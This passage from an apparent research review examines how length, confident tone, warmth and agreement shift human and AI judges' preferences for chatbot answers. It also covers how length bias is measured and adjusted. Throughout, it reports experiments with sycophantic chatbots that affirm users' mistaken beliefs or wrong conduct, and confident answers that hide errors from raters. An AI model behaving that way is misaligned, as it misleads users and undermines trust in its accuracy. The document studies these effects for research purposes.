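The effect may even change direction. Among the lawyers, the win rate rose across the first three groups and fell in the last. A test for a steady rise or fall could miss this pattern. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers of different lengths with its ordinary ones, those of 600 to 800 words won 71.2% of the time and those of 800 to 1,000 words won 67.0%. The drop among the lawyers could be chance, but people may also tire of very long answers. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the length gap,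 for example by making the lower-level answer 10%, 50% or 100% longer than the same excellent one.

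## Changing tone and agreement

Researchers can lengthen an answer without changing its claims, but changing only its tone or only how much it agrees with the user is harder. A model told to sound unsure may leave out facts, and an answer that agrees with a mistaken user must also be wrong.

### Cautious and authoritative answers

In the best-known experiment on tone, from 2023, Hosking and colleagues gave language models the hidden instructions described earlier, which made some answers cautious and others authoritative. As in their other experiment, separate groups of crowdworkers scored quality and marked errors. A third group rated how assertive the answers sounded, which confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone.

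The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | First rate as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
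| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

By the crowdworkers' marks, authoritative answers were the most accurate and cautious ones the least, but the researchers' checks found the opposite order. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. In one published example, a user asks how to make sloe gin. The cautious answer includes a disclaimer about limited knowledge of sloe gin and explains how to make ordinary gin instead, while the authoritative answer gives a recipe with quantities. A vote between these answers would reflect their large differences in content as well as tone.

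Crowdworkers' error rate was 5.4 points below the researchers' for cautious answers and 22.4 points below for authoritative ones. Part of that 17-point difference arises because the authoritative answers contained more errors to miss. When the model had no instruction, crowdworkers marked 21% as many errors as the researchers did. At that rate, the gaps would have been about 9.9 points for cautious answers and 19.4 for authoritative ones, a difference of 9.5. The remaining 7.5 points reflect a change in how readily crowdworkers marked errors. The totals don't show whether they marked the right answers, so some of the 7.1% of cautious answers they marked may have been accurate.

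The researchers' checks have limits too. They knew what the experiment was about, and a confident tone could also have influenced them. They describe their labels as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. The sample was also small. If they spread the 300 answers evenly over the five versions (two for tone, two for simple or complex language, and one with no instruction), each rate rests on about 60 answers. With so few, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, so the finding that a confident tone produced more errors is less secure than the finding that crowdworkers missed most errors in authoritative answers. The latter rests on the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%, which is much too large to be due to chance.

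The figures also leave out refusals. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without the instruction. If they mostly refused hard requests, their remaining answers covered easier topics, which could partly explain their lower error rate. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals doesn't significantly change their conclusions.

Tone also affected approval. Authoritative answers received slightly higher quality scores than ordinary ones, and cautious answers received the lowest. Because confidence shifted approval and correctness ratings in the same direction, comparing the two could show little or no gap.

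### Confident wording with the facts fixed

A researcher can vary confidence more cleanly by editing a few words:

- **Hedged (10 words):** I think it was Roald Amundsen, probably in December 1911.
- **Confident (10 words):** It was definitely Roald Amundsen, and certainly in December 1911.

The two sentences have the same length and name the same person and date, but they differ in meaning because "probably" signals that the answer might be wrong. It is sensible to trust the hedged version less, and outside the experiment that habit may help people if confident answers are right more often. The experiment measures what happens when confident and hedged answers are equally likely to be right.

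To find out whether a confident tone helps people judge answers or only makes them accept more of them, the researcher needs hedged and confident versions of wrong answers too. Suppose people judge 80% of confident right answers to be correct, and 60% of confident wrong ones. For hedged answers, the figures are 65% and 42%. Sensitivity (d′) is 0.59 in both cases, so the tone hasn't affected people's ability to tell right from wrong. The criterion moves from −0.09 for hedged answers to −0.55 for confident ones, which means people accept confident answers more readily whether or not they are true. With right answers alone, the researcher would see accuracy rise from 65% to 80% and might conclude that confidence helped people judge.

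Votes from Chatbot Arena suggest that people dislike answers that admit ignorance. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analyzed these votes and found that admitting limits was among the three least preferred properties for most kinds of request they highlight. This is weaker evidence about tone than a comparison of two answers edited to differ only in tone would give, because an answer that admits its limits often gives the user less of what they asked for.

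### Warmth

More recent experiments have varied warmth. In one of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. The reply was written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on how much participants felt they were in the right, or on how willing they were to repair the relationship. Both measures are about the conflict, so they don't show whether participants liked the warm replies more or thought them more accurate.

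People don't always prefer a warmer chatbot. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared coaching chatbots that encouraged physical activity. Going by median ratings, participants found the non-empathetic chatbot more enjoyable and more satisfying, and the empathetic one easier to use. The sample was so small that the researchers listed the individual ratings, which varied widely.

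Making a model warmer can change its accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* measured the two effects separately by having the original and the warmer model answer each question twice, once with the question alone and once after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Suppose the original model is wrong on 10% of questions alone and 18% with the suggestion, while the warm model is wrong on 15% and 30%. Warmth has then added 5 points of ordinary error and raised the effect of the suggestion from 8 points to 15. A study that asked people to rate the two models without checking the answers could not separate the effect of tone on the ratings from the effects of these two changes.

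### What counts as agreement

Researchers use "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user too much. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that they apply the term to behaviors as different as accepting a false claim, praising the user excessively and withholding criticism. A single instruction can produce several of these behaviors at once. When *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) compared chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, people's ratings differed by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement, 1.85 for obsequiousness and 0.46 for excitement. If people prefer one of these chatbots, the agreement, the flattery or the enthusiasm could be the reason.

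Flattery and agreement can also have separate effects. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed autonomous vehicles with chatbots that varied in manner and in whether they adapted their position to the user's. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI, but their attitudes to the vehicles changed little.

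The three main ways to study agreement are to rewrite an answer, show the same answer to people with different views, and assign people to chatbots that are more or less agreeable.

### Rewriting an answer to please the user

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure Scott reached the South Pole first. Am I right?" A researcher can add praise to a correct reply, as in "You clearly know your polar history, but it was Roald Amundsen." The praise doesn't change the fact, but it makes the reply longer as well as warmer, so the pair needs the same checks as a rewrite for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten pairs to study flattery.

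Unlike a change in tone, rewriting the reply to agree with the user's false belief makes the reply wrong. A rater who chooses it may like agreement, share the user's belief, or find the false account convincing.

In an early study of this kind, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) compared correct answers with convincingly written ones that endorsed a user's misconception. People sometimes preferred the false answers. The misconception belonged to the user in the prompt, not necessarily to the rater, so raters who made these choices weren't necessarily favoring their own views. The study measured only preference, so a rater who chose a false answer may have believed it, or may have preferred it despite judging the other answer more correct.

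In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues also looked for a preference for agreement in existing data. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they labeled features of answers in a public preference dataset and used a regression to show that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Li and colleagues similarly analyzed people's votes on answers to their own questions. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on 29 properties, and a regression estimated how often an answer would win if it were better on one property and equal on the rest. In the 388 conversations where the user had expressed an opinion, supporting that opinion was the property people favored most, ahead of rich information and good formatting. Avoiding minor errors was among the three they favored least.

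Across all kinds of request, an answer with fewer severe errors would win about 63% of the time if everything else were equal. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor errors. The votes don't show whether people noticed the errors. GPT-4-Turbo labeled the errors, and when the researchers checked its work, they agreed with about 85% of the errors it had detected.

An answer that supports the user's opinion may also be the better answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three preference datasets with an automatic grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences in favor of validation often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference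 for good answers to users who were right.

### The same text for people with different views

Researchers can avoid rewriting answers by showing the same one to raters who share its view and raters who don't. This keeps the length, tone and facts the same for everyone.

Both groups should rate answers on each side of an issue, because a difference in their ratings of a single answer may only mean that one group gives higher ratings in general. For example, supporters and opponents of a four-day workweek could each rate two answers from 1 to 7, one arguing for the policy and one against it.

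| | Answer in favor | Answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Opponents | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Supporters rate the favorable answer 1.2 points higher than opponents do, and opponents rate the other answer 0.4 points higher than supporters do. Averaging these differences gives an agreement effect of 0.8 points. Supporters' ratings are 0.4 points higher overall, which raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount, so it does not change the agreement effect.

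*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports results that fit this pattern. Participants gave their opinion on a topic, then discussed it with an AI model that took either an affirmative or a critical position. The more a participant favored the topic, the more competent they found the affirmative model (a correlation of 0.23) and the less competent they found the critical one (−0.20). People also trusted a model more when it shared their opinion. Because the two correlations have opposite signs, a general tendency to rate generously can't explain them, but opinion accounts for only about 4% to 5% of the variation in competence ratings. The wording also varied between conversations, so the answers being compared were less closely matched than fixed texts would be.

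The weakness of this design is that it does not assign people's views at random. Supporters of a four-day week may have read different studies from opponents, or may work in jobs where the arguments for it apply better. A supporter who rates the favorable answer as more accurate may therefore be drawing on real knowledge.

On questions of fact, comparing answers that agree with a rater to answers that disagree can become almost circular. People who believe that Scott reached the South Pole first will judge an answer that says so correct, because believing a claim means thinking it is true. To learn whether they also like being agreed with, a researcher has to compare which answer they prefer with which they judge correct, or vary agreement without relying on what people already believe.

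### Assigning people to agreeable or challenging chatbots

Random assignment solves the problem of preexisting views because people with every opinion end up in each group. But the chatbots have different conversations, so tone, information and advice may all change along with agreement.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict adapted from that forum. They read a reply that either affirmed their actions or sided with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

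Participants who received affirming replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1 to 2 points on a 7-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the replies' quality higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the researchers' 2025 preprint of the same title, which covers two of the experiments, quality ratings were 0.64 points higher for the imagined conflicts and 0.46 points higher for the real ones, or about 9% in each case.

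Nobody rated whether the replies were correct. The readers' verdicts are a rough standard for the imagined conflicts, but the real conflicts had no independent verdict. Participants' ratings of whether they were "in the right" also judge their own conduct, not the reply. The experiments therefore show that affirming replies won more approval and changed people's minds, but they don't measure the gap between how much people liked a reply and how correct they judged it to be.

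Conlon and Schwardmann got a different result with 1,510 people. Each participant faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. Half the chatbots behaved like an ordinary consumer product, and the other half were also told to help the person feel confident in their leaning. This extra instruction raised the share of the chatbot's points that supported the person's leaning from 62% to 77%.

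After each conversation, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyment from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. For 1% of participants, that choice determined which chatbot they got later. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. The share of participants who wanted it again was 1.5 percentage points lower, but this difference could be due to chance. These effects are small. By comparison, using OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised usefulness by 0.18 points.

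In this study's tasks with an objectively correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The more sycophantic chatbot left people more certain of their decisions but reduced errors less, though this last difference was not always statistically significant. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found a similar pattern in a problem-solving task, where a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of people's wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. Neither result shows how accurate people thought the chatbot was.

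### Do the outcome, the stakes or the task explain the conflict?

Cheng and colleagues found that people favored sycophantic AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly disliked more sycophancy. The choice of outcome can't fully explain this, because both studies asked about using the chatbot again and got opposite results. Still, different measures can capture different reasons for liking a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A question about usefulness would probably have shown a weaker preference for it than a question about feeling understood.

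Ratings can also change without any change in a chatbot's effect on people, as the title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports. A lower trust score therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped following its advice.

The stakes are a possible explanation, because many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study paid a bonus. Someone who stands to lose money has a reason to value good advice over reassurance. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the increase in quality was about 9% for both imagined and real conflicts, even though a real conflict should matter more to the participant. The confidence intervals overlap. The experiments also differed in format, so this is only a rough test, and personal stakes may not work like money.

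The task may also matter, because people discussing a quarrel may want support, while people estimating a tax bill want the right number. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help to test this by using policy questions without a correct answer, where agreement might be especially welcome. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three such questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, one had instructions to be mildly sycophantic, and one had instructions to be strongly sycophantic.

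On 5-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.64 points lower than the default for satisfaction, 0.78 lower for respect and 0.52 lower for trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three. Subtracting the published differences gives the default a higher satisfaction score than both, by 0.17 and 0.12 points. With about 50 people per version, a real difference of that size in either direction could easily go undetected.

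### The comparison chatbot

Naveed and Fain's results include both of the conflicting findings. People preferred the default chatbot to one that challenged them, but didn't prefer a more sycophantic chatbot to the default. The other two studies each cover only one of these comparisons. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that was less ready to endorse users' actions. They checked that the sycophantic one endorsed those actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot of ordinary agreeableness with a more agreeable one.

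| Study | Less agreeable chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | Effect of more agreement on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Less affirming than commercial systems | About as affirming as commercial systems | Higher quality, trust and intention to reuse |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy first | Default | Higher respect, satisfaction and trust |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
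| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to consumer products | Told to support the user's leaning | Slightly lower usefulness and enjoyment |

Approval seems to rise as a chatbot becomes less challenging, then level off once it is about as agreeable as today's ordinary products. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) fits this pattern. People trusted a balanced chatbot (5.49) and one that reinforced their views (5.17) more than one that opposed them (4.56). Most of the 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one, which is harder to reconcile with the pattern. Their choice fits if the neutral chatbot was less validating than an ordinary product, but counts against the pattern if the two were equally validating.

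The choice of comparison chatbot explains more of the disagreement between these studies than the outcome or the stakes do, but the task may also matter. None of the studies raised sycophancy above the default in conversations about personal conflicts, where people may want more support. A researcher could settle this by randomly assigning people to chatbots at four levels of agreeableness, from challenging to extremely agreeable, for both a personal conflict and a financial decision. If the comparison chatbot explains the disagreement, approval should level off at about the same point in both tasks. If the task matters, approval should keep rising for personal conflicts after it has leveled off for financial decisions.

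Naveed and Fain's title refers to an accuracy-approval gap, but they measured accuracy in separate tests of the models. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 82% for the accuracy-first version, 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. The participants never saw those answers, so the study doesn't show that they preferred inaccurate ones. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this, and add that their instructions changed tone along with agreement. Participants may therefore have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement.

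### Randomizing agreement and correctness

In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered a design that would separate agreement from correctness. Eight hundred people answer multiple-choice questions and, on 30 of them, see an answer presented as an AI's. A computer decides at random whether this answer agrees with their own. They state how likely they think it is to be correct and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. The explanations given with the answers follow prewritten templates, so that wording doesn't vary systematically with agreement or correctness.

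The cleanest comparison uses questions the person got wrong. Researchers randomly show the person an AI answer that either repeats their mistake or makes a different one. Because both answers are wrong and the assignment is random, a higher rating for the repeated mistake shows the effect of agreement. A correct AI answer can agree only with a person who was right, so comparing correct answers that agree with correct answers that disagree also compares questions people found easy with questions they found hard.

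Half the participants learn the correct answer before giving their star rating, and the other half learn it afterwards. Suppose people who don't yet know the answer rate the AI's answer 1.5 stars higher when it repeats their mistake than when it makes a different one, while people who do know rate it only 0.4 stars higher. The 0.4 stars can't come from believing the AI was correct, so they reflect a liking for agreement or sympathy for an understandable mistake. The other 1.1 stars would mostly come from wrongly believing the AI was correct. Learning the truth may change more than belief, though, because people who have just found out that they were wrong may be embarrassed by an AI that made the same mistake, or comforted by it.

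## Why the same raters yield different bias estimates

Studies of length bias select different pairs, compare the replies with different benchmarks and report the results on different scales. The same raters can therefore appear to have a bias of 1 point in one study and 30 points in another, with no mistake in either.

### One population, many figures

Suppose raters compare a long and a short answer in each of 1,000 pairs, and exactly one answer in each pair is correct. The long answer is correct in 600 pairs. Raters prefer it 80% of the time when it is correct and 50% of the time when it isn't. They judge it correct 75% of the time when it is correct and 40% of the time when it isn't.

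| | Long answer is correct | Short answer is correct | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Raters prefer the long answer | 480 | 200 | 680 |
| Raters judge the long answer correct | 450 | 160 | 610 |

A researcher can calculate several figures from these counts, and each answers a different question.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
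| Raw preference | 68% − 50% | 18 points | How strongly do choices favor length in this dataset? |
| Balanced preference | (80% + 50%)/2 − 50% | 15 points | How strongly would they favor it if long and short answers were correct equally often? |
| Raw approval-judgment gap | 68% − 61% | 7 points | How much more often do raters prefer long answers than judge them correct? |
| Balanced approval-judgment gap | 65% − 57.5% | 7.5 points | What would that gap be if long and short answers were correct equally often? |
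| Difference in wrong preferences | 50% − 20% | 30 points | How much more often do raters prefer the wrong answer when it is the long one? |
| Net judgment error | 61% − 60% | 1 point | Do raters judge long answers correct more often than they are? |
| All judgment errors | (150 + 160)/1,000 | 31% | How often are raters wrong about which answer is correct? |

The raw 18-point estimate would help a developer predict what a reward model will learn from this dataset, but it overstates the bias. Raters who always chose the correct answer would choose the long one in 60% of pairs, which is 10 points above chance. If correctness were balanced between long and short answers, the same raters' estimated bias would be zero.

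The 30 points are twice the balanced 15 because a preference for longer answers adds errors when the short answer is correct and removes them when the long one is. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of AI judges, defines length bias in the way that gives 30 points, as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. One study could therefore report 30 points and another 15 for identical raters.

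The 1-point net error is misleading for a different reason. Raters wrongly choose the long answer in 160 pairs and the short one in 150, so their mistakes almost cancel. But they are wrong 40% of the time when the short answer is correct and only 25% of the time when the long one is. If long and short answers were correct equally often, the net error would be 7.5 points. Balancing correctness also changes the split in the two-part identity. In the original pairs, raters prefer the long answer 8 points more often than it is correct, with 7 points from the approval-judgment gap and 1 from judgment errors. In balanced pairs the excess is 15 points, split equally between the two.

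### Lists and jargon in two kinds of pairs

Published studies often change the answer pairs and the raters as well as the calculation. Bharadwaj and colleagues used two methods to measure preferences for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

They first examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, which developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

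For the second measurement, GPT-4o used the RATE method to write 100 pairs for each cue, with the cue stronger in one version. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided the result. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, the version with more jargon in 20.9% and the flattering version in about half.

The correlation between a cue and people's choices averaged −0.12 across the five cues. If only one of the two answers has the cue, and the cue appears equally often in each position, that corresponds to people choosing the answer with the cue 44% of the time.

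The 65.5% preference is for lists alone, while the −0.12 is an average of five cues, so the two figures don't show that a preference became a slight dislike. The two methods gave different results for only two of the cues, lists and jargon. The preference for lists was even stronger in the rewritten pairs, where reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often. The preference for jargon was weaker, falling from 54.4% to 20.9%. For length, flattery and vagueness, the correlation with preference was about the same in both kinds of pairs.

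The estimates probably differ partly because the pairs contained different questions. About half of the largest group of Skywork pairs concern mathematics, and many others concern programming. Correct solutions to such problems may naturally use numbered steps and technical terms. The rewritten pairs for lists, jargon and length used one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. RATE's second rewrite also removed many of the other differences that accompany lists or technical language in ordinary answers.

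The cue measures differed too. In the Skywork pairs, GPT-4o recorded only whether an answer contained jargon, so a few technical terms could count. In the rewritten pairs, GPT-4o was instructed to use "advanced jargon". In one example, a plain sentence about blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". People may accept a little jargon but dislike a lot of it.

Natural pairs can also differ too little to reveal much. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that preferred answers in a large Anthropic dataset averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Most pairs differed little in length, so the small average difference doesn't show how people would react to an answer twice as long.

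### Who made the choices

Most of the Skywork preferences came from AI models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human. Of the dataset's 81,973 pairs, the reward model ArmoRM determined the preferred answer in 59,539 and GPT-4 in another 8,504 (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). Only about 17% had human labels, and nearly half of those came from a safety dataset in which a fixed rule favored refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues used version 0.2 of the dataset, so their exact proportions may differ.

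The 65.5% may therefore mostly reflect ArmoRM's preference for lists. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a cue and the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people. The researchers suggest that the reward models are biased because training amplified slight patterns in human preferences, but the models may instead have learned some of these preferences from the AI that labeled their training data.

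The researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific to judge the rewritten pairs, but judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required specialist knowledge. Taking a majority of three votes also makes a preference look stronger. If each person independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority would choose it only about 34% of the time.

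The even split on flattery is harder to interpret, because people may have barely cared about the flattery, or some may have liked it and others disliked it. The study's agreement score is consistent with either explanation. It gives 100% to a unanimous vote and 66.7% to a split vote, and flattery averaged 74.1%, close to the 75% expected if three people chose between the answers by flipping coins.

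The raters also hadn't written the questions. The researchers used generated ones such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", so any praise in the answers was for someone else's ideas. People may enjoy praise for their own ideas more, which is one reason not to compare this result directly with the conflicting results from live conversations with sycophantic chatbots. This difference probably doesn't explain the results for lists and jargon, because the Skywork labels didn't come from people rating answers to their own questions either.

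### Adjusting for length with a regression

Researchers can estimate what raters would choose if the answers were equally long, without rewriting them. This is easy in the invented population, where being longer doubles an answer's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing), and so does being correct. When the longer answer is correct, its odds are 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, so it wins 80% of the time. When the shorter answer is correct, the two advantages cancel and each answer wins half the time.

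A regression that included both length and correctness would recover this rule. With the effect of length removed, it would predict that raters prefer the long answer in 66.7% of the pairs where it is correct and 33.3% of the others, or 53.3% overall. Length therefore adds 14.7 points to the raw preference of 68%. A researcher without gold labels might attribute all 18 points above 50% to length and adjust the preference to 50%. That would also remove the 3.3 points that arise because long answers are correct more often.

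The best-known adjustment of this kind is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed for a benchmark called AlpacaEval. A GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The researchers then fit this equation to the judge's choices:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

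The logistic function turns the sum of the three terms into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term represents the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is a fitted coefficient multiplied by tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference). Because tanh levels off, each additional word matters less as the difference grows. To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

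Adjusting for length made it much harder to raise a score by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length can still affect the adjusted score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's adjusted win rate from 23% to 29%. The adjustment sometimes makes little difference. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka found that it changed their results by at most 6 points and never changed the winner.

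LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same method to human votes, adding length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model for Chatbot Arena. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression left out length and 0.031 when it included length, because answers with more list items also tend to be longer. Lists can therefore look more than three times as influential in the same votes, depending on what else is in the regression.

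Researchers also have to decide what counts as style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. Adjusting for loading time is reasonable when comparing the text of the answers, but not when predicting which chatbot people will enjoy using.

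### How an adjustment can remove quality

If better answers are usually longer, an adjustment for length can penalize quality. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges scored answers against lists of required points. Within a typical question, the correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74, because longer answers covered more of the required points. But two groups of AI-written answer sheets, averaging about 230 and 520 characters per answer, had almost equal average scores of 0.875 and 0.868. An adjustment based only on the within-question correlation would take away credit for completeness.

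Hu and colleagues found possible signs of this problem when they compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with three other kinds: the concise answers and the thorough answers described earlier, and answers written to be thorough, relevant and logical. People judged each kind twice, first against the ordinary answers and then against GPT-4 answers of similar length.

| Win rate | Concise | Thorough | Thorough, relevant and logical |
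|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge, raw | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| People, ordinary comparison answer | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| People, comparison answer of similar length | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |

The researchers conclude that the length-controlled rate is unreliable because it differs so much from people's choices. But people may favor length too, and a successful adjustment would then differ from their raw choices, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The last row is a better test. With lengths matched, people still preferred the thorough, relevant and logical answers 58.9% of the time, but the adjusted rate was 49.4%. The GPT-4 judge also preferred them 57.8% of the time when lengths were matched, so a difference between human and AI tastes doesn't explain the gap. The adjustment probably removed some real quality. Matching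 is imperfect too, because asking for a particular length may make the comparison answers worse.

Adjusting for length can also inflate a model's score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, keeping intact only strong ones about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple adjustment raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness. They reduced this to 12.2% by limiting the size of the length coefficient.

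*One Bias After Another* aims for a reward model that gives long and short answers equal scores when they are equally correct. Long answers can still score higher on average if they are correct more often. This standard may be too strict for tasks such as teaching, where a longer explanation can be more useful without being more correct.

Retraining a reward model can overcorrect in a similar way. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on examples in which the answer with a cue always lost. This brought the models' choices closer to people's for jargon and vagueness, but disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Both increases could be due to chance, but people liked the structured answers, so teaching a model to avoid them could easily make its choices less like theirs.

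### Total and direct effects

The total effect of length includes the effects of everything else that changes when an answer gets longer, such as added information and new mistakes. The direct effect is the effect of length with all of that held constant. Comparing the original Amundsen answer with the elaborated one roughly measures the total effect, while comparing the original with a good padded version comes closer to measuring the direct effect. The length reversal in the lawyers' study didn't isolate the direct effect, because the content may have changed too.

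"Direct effect" has another meaning in the work of Dubois and colleagues, because the cause they study is the choice of model. That choice can change both the content and the length of the answers. The total effect includes the influence of length, and the direct effect leaves it out. A company choosing a chatbot may want the total effect, because customers will read its answers at their usual length. The manager of a public ranking may want the direct effect, so that developers can't climb the ranking by making their models wordier.

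Length can also affect preferences by changing what raters believe. In the balanced population, the lean toward long answers is 15 points for preferences and 7.5 points for correctness judgments. Belief accounts for half of the preference lean only if each additional judgment that an answer is correct leads to one additional preference for it. Suppose judging an answer correct raises the chance of preferring it by only 60 points. Belief would then account for 4.5 of the 15 points (0.6 × 7.5) and something else for the other 10.5, even though the approval-judgment gap would still be 7.5 points.

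### Forced choices and ties

The invented raters had to choose an answer. Suppose they can now call a tie, and they do so in 30% of the balanced pairs. If they had to choose, they would have picked the long answer in 60% of those ties. With ties allowed, the long answer wins 47% of all comparisons and the short one wins 23%.

| How the researcher handles close pairs | Preference for the long answer | Points above 50% |
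|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | 65.0% | 15.0 |
| Drop the ties | 67.1% | 17.1 |
| Count each tie as half a win for each answer | 62.0% | 12.0 |

Nothing about the raters has changed, but the estimated bias ranges from 12 to 17.1 points.

Ties are common enough to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% in Chatbot Arena comparisons between pairs of models, rising to 21.1% when the models were closely matched. Dropping ties made differences between closely matched models look larger than counting each tie as half a win did. In the three datasets in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), ties made up 30% to 40% of comparisons. Ratings that ignored ties predicted later results 1% to 3% better, which suggests that a tie doesn't always mean two models are equally good, since both may have answered an easy question well.

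A rater may also use ties to avoid a difficult decision. In *GenArena* (2026), an AI judge compared pairs of images for which people had chosen a clear winner. When the judge could call a tie, it did so in nearly 40% of these pairs and agreed with people only 54.9% of the time. When it had to choose, agreement rose to 83.9%. A tie option can hide a preference that a forced choice would reveal, though a forced choice may record only a guess.

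### Percentage points and odds ratios

A study may report the effect of length in percentage points or as an odds ratio, the number by which length multiplies an answer's odds of winning. The same odds ratio can produce very different changes in percentage points. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 66.7%, but a 95% chance only to 97.4%. In percentage points, length will therefore seem to matter more in a study of closely matched answers than in one where the better answer is obvious.

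Whether bias is measured in percentage points or as an odds ratio can change which group looks more biased. Suppose extra length raises novices' preference for an answer from 50% to 60% and experts' from 90% to 95%. The effect in percentage points is twice as large for novices, but the odds ratio is higher for experts (2.1 versus 1.5).

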